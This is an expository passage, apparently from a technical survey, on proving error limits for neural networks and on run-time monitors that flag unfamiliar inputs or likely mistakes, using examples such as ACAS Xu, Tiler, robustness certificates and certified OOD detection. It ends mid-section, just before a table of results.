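The extra network can also make mistakes. If 20% of images show a right-hand bend and the extra network misses 1% of those, the proof doesn't cover 0.2% of all images, and these trigger no warning. Cheng and colleagues call this share γ. They claim the guarantee only with probability 1 − γ, and only if the main network's output is safe for every training image the extra network misses. Engineers have to estimate γ from data, so the guarantee still depends on the distribution of inputs.

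The extra network failed on some questions. When the team trained it to recognise traffic in neighbouring lanes, it did about as well as random guessing. A network that only computes where to drive probably discards that information before its last layers. The method is therefore limited to requirements about things that the late layers still represent.

The training images came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varying weather and from different lanes. The study shows that such proofs are possible on a complex network, but it reports no warning rates, so it does not establish whether drivers would tolerate the monitor. Building the region from neighbourhoods of the training images, as in Cheng's monitor with a guarantee against false alarms, would reduce the warnings but make the proof harder.

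### From one known answer to a whole cell

When a network has only a few inputs, engineers can try to prove the stronger requirement that its output is close to the correct value. The cell-by-cell method that Clavière describes for Collins Aerospace proves a limit on the error throughout each cell.

A data point gives the correct value at only one place in a cell. To extend it to the rest, let N(x) be the network's output, T(x) the correct value, and c a data point in the cell. For every other input x in the cell,

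|N(x) − T(x)| ≤ |N(x) − N(c)| + |N(c) − T(c)| + |T(c) − T(x)|

Reachability analysis bounds the first term, how far the network's output can move from its value at c. The second term is the measured error at c. The third is how far the correct value can move, which engineers have to know from another source, such as a physical limit on how fast the quantity can change.

In the two-input network from earlier, consider the cell around c = (0.6, 0.4) in which each input can move by up to 0.1. The output is 0.2 at c and stays between 0 and 0.4 in the cell, so the first term is at most 0.2. If the correct value is 0.25 at c and changes by at most 0.1 within the cell, the error anywhere in the cell is at most 0.2 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.35. If the inputs can move by only 0.05, the limit falls to 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.2.

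If engineers tolerate an error of 0.25, the large cell fails and the small one passes. The rest of the large cell then needs more small cells, each with its own data point. The Collins method therefore samples or generates new data where a proof fails, and uses rules of thumb to choose splits that need as little new data as possible.

Looser bounds on the network also increase the amount of data needed. Interval arithmetic gives an output range of [−0.2, 0.4] for the large cell, so the first term becomes 0.4 and the total 0.55. But splitting a cell cannot reduce the measured error. If the network were wrong by 0.3 at c, every cell around c would fail, and engineers would have to retrain the network or leave that area unproved.

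The assumption about the correct value is the weakest part of the argument. If an engineer assumes that a wing's lift always changes slowly, the proof can be valid, but the assumption is false near a stall, and the real error there may be far above the proved limit. The assumption is easier to defend when the network replaces an existing table or simulation that engineers can examine.

Repeated splitting also has to stop at some point. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) proves that the region-splitting part of the VeRAPAk verifier always finishes and works correctly, assuming that the component that checks each region is correct.

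### Cells for images

Images have too many pixels for the input space to be divided into cells, but the scene an image shows may depend on only a few quantities. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) uses this to prove error limits for a network that estimates the sideways position and angle of a camera above an idealised road from a 32 × 32 pixel grey image. The camera can be up to 40 units (about 2 metres) to either side of the centreline and can turn up to 60° either way.

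Their algorithm, Tiler, divides the camera positions into cells instead of the images. For each cell, it computes the range of values that each pixel can take as the camera moves within the cell. A verifier then finds the range of the network's output for that box of pixel values. If the true offset is between l and u, and the network's estimate is between l′ and u′, then

error ≤ max(u′ − l, u − l′)

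For a cell with offsets from 1.0 to 1.1 and estimates from 0.9 to 1.3, the error is at most 0.3. The cell defines the correct value, so no assumption about it is necessary. The formula slightly overestimates the error because it compares every estimate in the cell with every true offset in it. Even a perfect network would get an error limit of 0.1 here, the width of the cell.

Tiler used 960,000 cells, each 0.1 units by 0.1°, and took about 15 hours on 40 processors. It proved that the error in the offset never exceeds 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres. That is a large error on a road, but the proved limit was below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres, in 99% of the cells. Testing positions within each cell found an actual error of 9.12 units, so most of the 12.66 comes from a real fault in the network. Engineers can use a map of the limits to locate that fault.

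Smaller cells gave tighter limits but required more calculations. However, cells wider than 0.2 also took longer in total, because many more neurons could be either on or off within each cell, which made the exact calculations much slower.

The run-time check is more awkward than the proof. The system cannot look up the right cell because that requires the camera's position, which the network is supposed to estimate. It can instead search for a stored pixel box that contains the new image. Yang and Rinard point out that a box may also contain images the camera could never take. The network's output for such an image is close to its output for some genuine image, but there is no true position to compare it with.

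An image outside every box cannot come from the modelled scene, so it should trigger a warning. A real camera would trigger the warning far too often. In the idealised scene, the top half of the image is always sky, and every sky pixel has exactly the same value. Slight noise in one sky pixel would put an image outside all 960,000 boxes.

A proof can allow for noise, as *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (2022) does for a network that estimates how much fuel is left in an aircraft. The proof covers noise of up to three standard deviations, which accounts for 96.81% of the probability, so about 3% of cases remain outside it. Verification took 0.731 seconds per cell and 1.52 hours in total, which implies about 7,500 cells.

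The proved limits on the fuel error were much higher than the errors random sampling found. To learn why, the researchers ran the worst point the verifier had found in each cell through the original equations and the network. The resulting errors were close to the proved limits, so the limits were fairly tight and the random samples had missed the worst cases. This is good evidence for using a proof in addition to random tests.

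### Falling back on the original tables

A warning is useful only if the system has a safe fallback. For the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, the fallback is the tables of correct advice that its networks reproduce. The tables need about 4 gigabytes, but current flight computers have only a few hundred megabytes. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses a network wherever a proof succeeds and keeps the original table entries elsewhere.

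The network gives one of five kinds of advice: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The researchers divide the input space into boxes whose corners are points in the table. A box passes if all the advice the network can give inside it also appears at one or more of its corners. In 87% of boxes, the table gives the same advice at every corner, so the network must give that advice throughout the box to pass. In the others, the network may switch from one corner's advice to another's anywhere in the box.

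In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation is in one of the boxes that failed. If it is, the system uses the table; otherwise it uses the network. Storing only the failed boxes saves memory, but a situation outside the whole domain is not in a failed box either, so a separate check on the range of each input has to catch it.

The researchers checked 304,000 boxes for each of three network designs. A fast incomplete verifier, DeepPoly, took about 15 minutes per design, and slower complete verifiers then took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it could not decide. For the two designs they selected, the failed boxes take up about 4 kilobytes, or roughly 170 boxes at 24 bytes each. Christensen and colleagues give higher figures for the same study, 162 and 39 kilobytes. Even 162 kilobytes would be at most about 2% of the boxes, so very little of the space is left without a proof.

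However, those boxes cover only part of the input space, because the researchers fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only cases where the aircraft have already lost their vertical separation. They argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case, but this doesn't prove safety at other speeds. The full input space has about 36.8 billion boxes, or 121,000 times as many. At the same rate, the fast verifier would take about three and a half years and the complete ones more than 600 years. Newer verifiers and more computers would greatly reduce these times, but computing time still grows quickly with a few more variables.

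Christensen and colleagues avoid these proofs by checking and correcting the networks only at grid points. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, so its advice may be wrong for the real situation. Rounding can shift the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. The original tables interpolate between grid points instead.

This version is small and fast. The horizontal system takes up 4.76 mebibytes and the vertical one 222.83, nearly all of it for stored corrections. A more compact format could reduce the vertical system to about 20 mebibytes. Each answer takes less than 50 microseconds on an ordinary processor, and the system needs only one answer per second. But these are simplified prototypes, and a grid for the full ACAS Xu specification would have around 1.2 billion points per network instead of 53,792.

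Showing that the networks match the tables also doesn't show that the aircraft will avoid collisions. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, tried to prove collision avoidance directly. For each cell, they first computed all the advice the networks could give. They then computed which cells the aircraft could reach by following that advice, and repeated this step by step. If no sequence of steps leads to a collision, the system is safe under the assumed flight behaviour.

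For the vertical system, this took 52.5 million verifier queries, covering nine networks and nine kinds of advice. The researchers limited the number of queries by using small cells in critical areas and larger ones elsewhere. They also had to assume that aircraft move in a more restricted way than the designers of the original tables had assumed, so the proof would not cover a pilot who responds differently.

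### Regions grown from labelled data

DeepSafe, which Gopinath, Katz and colleagues published in 2018, needs labelled examples but not a complete table. It groups the examples into clusters that each contain a single class and draws a region around the centre of each cluster. A verifier then checks whether the network assigns any other class to an input in the region. If it finds a counterexample, DeepSafe shrinks the region and the verifier checks again. When a full proof fails, DeepSafe can still prove that the network never assigns one particular wrong class within the region. The team applied it to handwritten digits and ACAS Xu.

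Clustering places the regions where the data are, so the verifier does not spend time on empty parts of the space. A run-time check would also need little computation, since it only has to compare the new input's distance from each centre with the radius of that region. But DeepSafe assumes that every input in a region has the same correct class as the examples. If a region contains a small pocket where the correct class is different and there are no examples, the proof will guarantee the wrong class there. The proof does not cover inputs between the regions.

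### How far trained networks can disagree

For many tasks, engineers have no table, formula or labelled data for the conditions that worry them. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) instead compare several networks trained separately on the same task. They expect networks that have learned the task correctly to give similar answers, and the others to go wrong in different ways.

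To compare two networks, the method joins them into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. A verifier then checks whether any input in a chosen range makes the two outputs differ by at least α. A binary search over α narrows down the largest possible difference. For example, if the difference is known to be at most 16, the first check uses α = 8. If no input makes the outputs differ by that much, the next check uses 4, and if some input does reach 4, the one after uses 6. After ten checks, the largest difference is known to within an interval about 0.016 wide.

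A network's disagreement score is the average of its largest differences from each of the other networks. If networks A and B differ by at most 1, A and C by at most 8, and B and C by at most 9, the scores are 4.5 for A, 5 for B and 8.5 for C, so C is removed first. Amir and colleagues removed the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculated the scores, and repeated this until the remaining scores were similar or they reached a set number of rounds.

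The networks tested all did well under training conditions. The range of inputs for the comparison included much harsher conditions. All the networks were then run in those conditions to see which did poorly.

| Task | New conditions | Inputs | Networks at start | Poor in new conditions | Networks kept | Poor networks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Much longer track | 4 | 16 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
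| Driving a car out of a valley | More distant goal | 2 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Controlling internet congestion | Much heavier congestion | 30 | 16 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Adding two of ten numbers | Range 100 times wider | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

These are strong results, especially for congestion control, whose 30 inputs are far too many to divide into cells. The addition test was easier than it looks, because the researchers had picked the five best and five worst of 50 networks. The method also discarded some good networks, which matters little if engineers need only one.

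Computing the largest differences exactly seems to help. When the researchers instead estimated them from 1,000 random inputs, the method kept some poor networks in two of five experiments. Searching for large differences by following gradients also kept poor networks in some cases, though it worked as well as verification on one set of congestion controllers. But drawing 1,000 samples takes far less computing time than verification, which needed 24,000 queries in the congestion tests, 12 of which hit a 12-hour limit without finishing. A fairer comparison would give sampling the same computing time.

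Networks can agree on a wrong answer, and Amir and colleagues say that their method cannot guarantee correctness. Networks trained on flights without a stall could agree closely and all wrongly predict that lift keeps growing. The method also assumes that each task has one right solution. If a vehicle can safely pass an obstacle on either side, two good networks may disagree completely.

However, if the comparison proves that two networks never differ by more than α in a range, and one of them has an error of at most e on an input there, the other's error on that input is at most e + α. The system can check whether an input is in the range by comparing each of its values with a lower and an upper limit. Engineers have to choose those limits in advance, which for the congestion controller took expert knowledge of networking.

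### Putting an image generator in front of the network

The taxiing test in VNN-COMP put an image generator in front of the network so the verifier could work with a few numbers instead of pixels. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, use the same arrangement and train the generators on the network's own training images. They call the method DFV, for distribution-based falsification and verification.

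Training shapes the generator so that each of its input numbers follows a standard normal distribution. If a generator takes two numbers and the box lets each range from −3 to 3, the box covers about 99.5% of what the generator would produce at random. With 512 numbers, the same limits cover only about 25%, because at least one number usually falls outside them. Widening the limits to ±5 raises the share to 99.97% but makes the proof harder.

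The first test used a network that classifies small pictures of clothing. It had 20 requirements, for example that any picture classified as a sneaker must score higher for "sandal" than for "shirt". The researchers ran each of three verifiers five times on each requirement, giving 100 problems per verifier. None of the verifiers proved any requirement for the network alone. With the generator in front of the network, one verifier, nnenum, proved 25 of the 100.

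To make the proofs possible, the researchers used a tiny generator with two input numbers and 24 hidden neurons, which can produce images of only a narrow variety of clothes. The proofs therefore cover only a small part of what a real user might photograph. The verifiers could not handle a second network, which steers a drone from images of 200 × 200 pixels and has more than 475,000 neurons, so the researchers only searched for counterexamples.

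Without a generator, the search found violations of all ten requirements for the drone, but the images looked like random noise. With one type of generator, it found violations of six requirements, and with another type, only two. The generated images contained roads, trees and horizons, so they are much more useful to an engineer who wants to fix the network. But the result depends heavily on the generator. If the search finds no violation, the generator may be unable to produce the images that cause one.

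DFV also lacks a practical run-time check. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce exactly. A generator with two input numbers can produce only a two-dimensional surface in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and a real photo will almost never lie exactly on it. A monitor could measure the distance from the photo to the closest image on the surface, but the guarantee would apply only if the verifier also allowed every pixel to change by that much, which brings back the problems of pixel boxes. For now, DFV is better suited to finding faults before deployment than to guaranteeing individual outputs afterwards.

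## Checking the neighbourhood of the new input instead

The monitors in the last two sections compare each new input with regions that engineers computed in advance. A system can instead try to compute a robustness certificate for each input as it arrives, which proves that small changes to the input won't change the network's classification, and warn the operator if the proof fails. This check rests on the plausible assumption that the network's classification of an unfamiliar input is uncertain, so a small change should be enough to alter it. In tests, the check caught many mistakes on familiar images but was mostly poor at detecting unfamiliar ones.

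### Catching mistakes on familiar images

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed using certificates this way in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020). They define an input's robustness radius as the largest distance within which no change to the input alters the predicted class. A verifier can find this radius by binary search. Once engineers have chosen a minimum radius, the deployed system needs only one verification attempt per input, at that radius.

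They tested the idea on a network that classifies handwritten digits with 98.62% accuracy, using 100 digits it got right and 100 it got wrong:

| Minimum radius | Correct digits rejected | Misclassified digits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 97% |

Out of 10,000 digits, this network gets 138 wrong. At those rates, a minimum radius of 0.010 would reject about 104 of them along with about 296 correct answers, so roughly one rejection in four would be justified. The error rate among the accepted digits would fall from 1.4% to about 0.4%.

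An exact verifier took 11 seconds per attempt on a network of only 100 neurons. A fast incomplete verifier took less than a second, and the radii it found were 44–100% of the exact ones, except where it could prove nothing. Correctly classified inputs still had much larger radii than misclassified ones, so the looser proofs were good enough. But Liu and colleagues left out images that belong to none of the network's classes, which an OOD detector most needs to catch.

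A team from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and the Technical University of Munich tested both uses in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*. For familiar images, they trained small networks on ten kinds of German traffic sign and used GPUPoly, a fast, incomplete GPU-based verifier. Rejecting images without a certificate at a modest margin removed about 75% of the misclassified images and about 11% of the correctly classified ones.

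The network classified about 90 images correctly and 8 wrongly, and had certificates for about 80 of the correct ones and 2 of the wrong ones. Accepting only the certified images therefore cut the error rate from about 8% to 2.4%. Six of the 16 rejected images were misclassified, far more than random rejection would catch. The team found a similar trade-off when the certificates covered small rotations, shears and changes of scale instead of changes to each pixel.

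The check became less useful as the images got harder. The AUC in this table measures how well the certified margin ranks correct answers above wrong ones, for a normally trained convolutional network:

| Test images | Network's accuracy | AUC of certified margin |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.7% | 85.7% |
| Blurred | 91.7% | 79.7% |
| Rotated by up to 30° | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| Rescaled by a factor of 0.1 to 1 | 38.6% | 50.9% |

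The network was wrong on more than 60% of the rescaled signs, which is when an operator would most need warnings. The certificates were no better than guessing at identifying which answers were wrong.

For larger networks, *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) estimates the radius instead of proving it. It computes one direction in which a small change should quickly weaken the network's answer, then searches along it until the predicted class changes. The true radius can't be larger than this distance but may be smaller, so the estimate is not a certificate. A faster version assumes that the top score's lead shrinks at a constant rate. If the lead is 3 and shrinks by 100 per unit of change, the estimated radius is 0.03.

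The natural baseline is the network's *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its top class, which takes almost no extra computation. On CIFAR-10, the fast estimate detected mistakes better than confidence did (an AUC of 95.7% against 93.7%) but processed fewer images per second (825 against 952). On ImageNet, the slower search did worse than confidence, with an AUC of 84.7% against 86.8%.

Larger radii do not improve detection by themselves. In one of Yan and Weng's networks, the median radius was 0.00089 for correct answers and 0.00017 for wrong ones. Training on adversarial examples raised these to 0.0033 and 0.00049, but the AUC fell from 82.9% to 82.5%. Detection depends on correct and wrong answers having different radii, and this training made the network more stable around both.

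Even an exact radius could not show that an answer is right, because a network's output can be stable but wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that certifying correctness would require having the right answer already.

### Missing unfamiliar images

The Fraunhofer team then used certificates to separate traffic signs from other pictures. They compared them with four standard detectors: confidence, a refinement of it called ODIN, energy, and Mahalanobis distance. The networks now had to recognise all 43 kinds of sign, and the OOD images in this table are CIFAR-10 photos:

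| Extra training | AUC of certificates | AUC of standard detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 18.9% | 97.7–99.9% |
| Adversarial examples, one-step | 57.9% | 61.4–66.9% |
| Adversarial examples, many-step | 55.4% | 54.1–73.8% |
| Random noise | 60.4% | 60.9–67.1% |

Outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about unrelated pictures, in this case crops from ImageNet. It made the standard detectors excellent and the certificates much worse than guessing. The certificates' AUC of 18.9% means that a random photo had a larger certified margin than a random traffic sign about 81% of the time. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the signs, the certificates accepted 99.3% of the photos, while the standard detectors accepted at most 0.6%.

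A likely reason is that a certificate depends on how steeply the scores change as well as on how far apart they are. Suppose the top score for a traffic sign leads by 5, and that lead can shrink by at most 100 per unit of change in the pixels. The top score then stays ahead under any change smaller than 0.05. Suppose the lead for a photo of a frog is only 0.2 but can shrink by at most 1 per unit. It then holds under any change smaller than 0.2, so the frog's certificate is four times as large even though its top scores are nearly equal. Outlier exposure trains a network to give nearly equal scores to such photos, so a detector based on confidence flags the frog easily.

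The results for handwritten digits were mixed. The convolutional networks in this table had either no extra training or training with random noise. The fully connected network had outlier exposure with medical images of organs.

| Digit network | OOD images | Certificates | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, no extra training | Letters | 81.9% | 79.3% | 91.4% |
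| | Japanese characters | 87.1% | 85.5% | 92.0% |
| | Clothes | 78.3% | 85.7% | 91.9% |
| Convolutional, noise | Letters | 84.8% | 73.5% | 91.6% |
| | Japanese characters | 90.2% | 87.4% | 89.7% |
| | Clothes | 82.4% | 81.3% | 82.7% |
| Fully connected, outlier exposure | Letters | 82.3% | 90.6% | 90.5% |
| | Japanese characters | 92.1% | 98.2% | 97.0% |
| | Clothes | 87.7% | 97.9% | 97.3% |

Certificates detected unfamiliar images better than confidence did in five of the six tests on convolutional networks, and they beat all four standard detectors on Japanese characters with the noise-trained network, so they carry some information about unfamiliar images. But Mahalanobis distance did better than certificates in eight of the nine tests and needs no verifier.

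Certificates are also slow to compute. On the team's largest network, with 31,360 neurons, GPUPoly took about 20 minutes to check 1,000 images at a single margin, or 1.2 seconds per image. To keep up with a camera that takes 30 images a second, it would have to be 36 times as fast.

Brau and colleagues describe networks that avoid this extra computation because they are built to limit the Lipschitz constant L of their scores. For straight-line distance, the top score's lead over the second-highest, divided by √2·L, is then a certified radius, and the system needs only the scores it has already computed. But L is the same for every input, so the radius ranks inputs in the same order as the lead. The radius therefore guarantees stability, but it detects unfamiliar inputs no better than a threshold on the lead.

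### Why distant inputs are easy to certify

ReLU networks can be most confident far from any training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* by multiplying an input x by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a straight line.

Each on/off pattern of the neurons corresponds to a convex region of the input space with flat sides. A straight line that leaves a convex region can never re-enter it, and there are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually stay in one. From then on no neuron switches, and every score changes at a constant rate as α grows.

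The two-input network from earlier sections shows the effect. Let h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) be the score for class A and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) the score for class B. The training point (0.6, 0.4) scores 0.2 for A and 0 for B. Multiplying it by α gives

h₁ = 0.2α and h₂ = max(0, α − 1)

Neither neuron switches again once α is above 1. Class B overtakes class A at α = 1.25, and its lead is then 0.8α − 1:

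| α | Input | Class | Lead | Confidence | Robustness radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | A | 0.2 | 55% | 0.1 |
| 10 | (6, 4) | B | 7 | 99.9% | 3.5 |
| 100 | (60, 40) | B | 79 | almost 100% | 39.5 |

A check that requires a radius of at least 0.2 would reject the training point and accept the two distant inputs.

Hein and colleagues prove that if no two classes have scores with identical slopes in any region, then for almost every direction the confidence in some class approaches 100% as α grows. The small network breaks this condition in some directions. At (−α, 0), both neurons are off and both scores are zero, so the confidence stays at 50%. Hein and colleagues consider such a tie hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant.

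The Fraunhofer team extended the result from confidence to certificates. Write f_k for the score of class k and S(αx) for the neighbourhood that the verifier checks around αx. For almost every x other than zero, there is an α and a predicted class k such that

f_k(z) − f_t(z) > 0 for every z in S(αx) and every other class t

The theorem has the same condition on slopes, and it also requires the whole neighbourhood to fit inside the last region. A box of fixed size usually fits far enough out, because the sides of the region get further away as α grows, unless the line runs parallel to one of them. In the example, the nearest side is where x₁ = x₂, at a distance of 0.1α, so a box of radius 1 fits once α reaches 10. No neuron switches inside such a box, so linear relaxation is exact and even a fast incomplete verifier can complete the proof. When the team tried this on one input, the largest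 margin they could certify grew in proportion to α.

They concede that the theorem rarely applies to images, because pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1. An image network never receives the equivalent of (60, 40). Networks that read physical sensors may have no such limit, but engineers can reject extreme readings with a simple range check on each input.

High confidence is also a problem for images with valid pixel values. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident about them. The median factor was 1.5 for a digit network and 28.1 for a house-number network, and most of the resulting images had impossible pixel values. They then moved those values back into the range 0 to 1. On each of four image collections, the normally trained network was still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images. The theorem does not predict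 this result, and the experiment measured confidence, not certificates.

The theorem is also a weak explanation for the traffic-sign results, although the Fraunhofer team presents them as confirmation of it. The photos had pixel values within the normal range. For the three networks without outlier exposure, certificates also did better than guessing against all three collections of OOD images, so the signs tended to have larger margins than the photos. The flat scores that outlier exposure produces fit this pattern better.

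Some classifiers avoid this problem. Hein and colleagues show that in a radial basis function network, where each score is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training examples, confidence falls to an even split between the classes far from the data. For ReLU networks, they propose training on noise images altered to produce high confidence. On CIFAR-10, this raised the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3, so the network still became overconfident, but typically only at larger scalings. Other training methods give provable limits on confidence, but only around particular inputs or with extra components.

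### Measuring distance to the other classes

A counterfactual is an altered version of an input that the network assigns to a different class, usually the closest one that a search can find. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, turn it into a detector. They work with the activations z of the last hidden layer and look for a counterfactual z_c for every class c other than the predicted one:

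score = average over c of ‖z_c − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖

Here μ is the average activation over the training data, and a low score means the input is probably OOD. Dividing by the distance from μ reduces the problem with distant inputs. Far out along a straight line, the distance to the other classes and the distance to μ both grow in proportion to α, so their ratio levels off, though possibly at a value typical of familiar inputs.

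The simplest version uses the nearest training example that the network assigns to class c as the counterfactual. This is quick, but the example may be well beyond the decision boundary, so its distance is not a certificate. The table gives averages over four collections of OOD images for each network. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted. For CIFAR-10, the table gives the results of the better of two search methods.

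| Training images | AUC | FPR95 | Best AUC of eight other detectors | Best FPR95 of eight other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 25.8% | 93.4% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.1% | 13.8% | 82.9% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 92.6% | 33.6% | 90.2% | 35.0% |

The CIFAR-100 result is surprising and needs replication. The other detectors did worse or only slightly better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, while this one did much better. Stoica and colleagues suggest that measuring the distance to more classes makes the score more accurate. But when they used only the 25 most likely classes, FPR95 rose to just 14.9%, so the number of classes seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

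Scoring one CIFAR-100 image on an ordinary processor took 8.7 milliseconds with all 100 classes and 2.2 milliseconds with 25. The method can also show an operator the training images behind a warning. In one test, a network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3, although the activations for that image were closer to those of a 2. An operator who sees the training images of 2s and 3s can tell that the new digit matches neither.

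### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Certificates are much better at catching mistakes than at recognising unfamiliar inputs, so their value depends on which of the two a monitor should do. An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the network's answer can be right or wrong:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary photo of a dog, classified as a dog | An ordinary photo of a dog, classified as a cat |
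| Unfamiliar input | A badly overexposed photo of a dog, still classified as a dog | A picture of a dinosaur, when the network has no class for dinosaurs |

A perfect OOD detector flags the two unfamiliar inputs, while a perfect error monitor flags the two that the network gets wrong. Their results differ for the misclassified dog, which only the error monitor flags, and the overexposed dog, which only the OOD detector flags.

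*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that engineers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. The researchers ran 54 tests, pairing each of three familiar image collections with nine kinds of OOD images and using two networks for each pairing. The OOD inputs were images from new classes, altered photos (brighter, blurred or pixelated) and adversarial examples.

They first simulated a perfect OOD detector using the known labels for which images were OOD. When the OOD images showed new classes, every answer the network gave on them was wrong. The perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests, because those errors were on images that were not OOD. With altered photos and adversarial examples, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

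These figures depend on the mix of images. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of familiar images and all unfamiliar ones. With 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,500 errors, or 95%. With 10,000 familiar images and only ten unfamiliar ones, it catches ten of 510 errors, or 2%. So a perfect OOD detector could miss nearly all the errors in a service where unfamiliar inputs are rare.

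The researchers also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on the goal. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out as much at catching OOD images. A team that wants to catch errors could easily pick the wrong monitor if it relied on published OOD results.

Another argument is that a network's errors are easier to define than OOD inputs, because anyone with labelled images can count the errors. When the researchers brightened CIFAR-10 photos, accuracy at one brightness level fell by about 13 percentage points but stayed above 80%, and there is no objective way to tell whether those photos are OOD. They also cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that even ordinary test images almost never lie between training images in the strict geometric sense.

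Labels are often missing for the inputs that matter most. As brightness increases, a photo of a dog eventually becomes a white rectangle, and the researchers ask whether such an image should keep its label. A picture without a runway has no correct distance from the centreline. Engineers can count every answer to such a picture as wrong, but then they have to decide which pictures have no correct answer, which brings back the problem of defining OOD inputs. They also can't count errors on kinds of input that nobody has collected.

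A right answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. If a network correctly identifies a runway in a snowstorm but its training data contained no snow, engineers have little reason to expect its next answer in snow to be right. A warning is then reasonable for a landing system, even though an error-based evaluation would count it as a false alarm. Counting errors is still the better test wherever labels exist, because wrong answers cause harm.

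Designing a monitor around errors brings a smaller benefit than changing how engineers evaluate it. Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, in *SENA* (2023), built one that learns from the network's mistakes on its own training data. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Record the activations of the training images in the class at the last hidden layer, keeping right and wrong answers apart.
2. Among the right answers, keep a small set from the areas where activations are most densely packed.
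3. Measure the distances within this set, and from this set to the wrong answers.
4. Place a threshold where the two groups of distances overlap, at the average of the overlapping distances plus one standard deviation.
5. In service, measure the new input's average distance to the stored set for the predicted class, and warn if it exceeds the threshold.

The team compared SENA with the box monitor and three detectors that use the output scores, and counted a warning as correct only if the network was wrong. No monitor could use OOD images to set its threshold. With new classes, SENA and the box monitor each did best in eight of 16 tests. With altered photos, SENA did best in four of 16 tests, while the box monitor did best or tied for best in nine. Both gave many false alarms on the altered photos, because the alterations changed the activations but often left the network's answer right.

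The plain box monitor therefore performed about as well as a monitor built to catch errors. It also leaves out misclassified training images when it builds its boxes. In the 54-test study, one network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but including such images made the boxes much larger. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of warnings that were correct stayed at 68%.

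The Fraunhofer team recommends combining certificates, which catch unstable answers, with an OOD detector, which catches unfamiliar inputs. However, the combination can raise more false alarms than either check alone. If the certificate check rejects 11% of correct answers and the OOD detector rejects 5%, together they reject between 11% and 16%, depending on how much the rejections overlap. An error on a familiar input that lies far from any decision boundary would still pass both checks.

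## Proving limits on the detector's own mistakes

Most detectors rely on a neural network, so an attacker can fool them with small changes to the input. *HALO* (2025) considers attacks that cause either misses or false alarms. Researchers have proved limits on both kinds of mistake. Limits on false alarms are much easier to prove because they require only in-distribution data, while every limit on misses depends on an assumption about the OOD inputs.

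### Low confidence around known OOD images

Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about unrelated pictures, works well as long as nobody alters those pictures. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested such a network on CIFAR-10. Its confidence separated CIFAR-10 photos from CIFAR-100 photos with an AUC of 92.4%. They then searched for the most misleading changes to the CIFAR-100 photos, altering each colour value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. These changes are hardly visible, but they reduced the AUC to 11.0%.

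Their own method, GOOD, trains a network so that interval propagation can prove low confidence throughout a box around each OOD image. Confidence depends only on the differences between the class scores. If dₖₗ is a proved limit on how far the score of class k can exceed that of class l anywhere in the box, with dₖₖ = 0, then

confidence ≤ the largest value, over all classes k, of 1 / Σₗ exp(−dₖₗ)

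With ten classes, if no score can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9/e), or about 23%, compared with 10% under complete uncertainty.

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

(average classification loss on the training images) + κ · (average of log(1 + d²/2) over the OOD images)

Here d is the largest of the limits dₖₗ for an OOD image, and κ sets the weight of the second term. The logarithm keeps d, which is enormous early in training, from outweighing the first term. The OOD images came from a subset of 50 million small web pictures.

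Bitterwolf and his co-authors score the result with a *guaranteed AUC*. It compares the ordinary confidence on each familiar image with the highest confidence that the proof allows in the box around each OOD image, so no attack of that size can push the AUC any lower. Ordinary networks get 0%, because the method has no useful limit for them. The boxes allow changes of 0.3 for digits, 0.03 for house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR-10:

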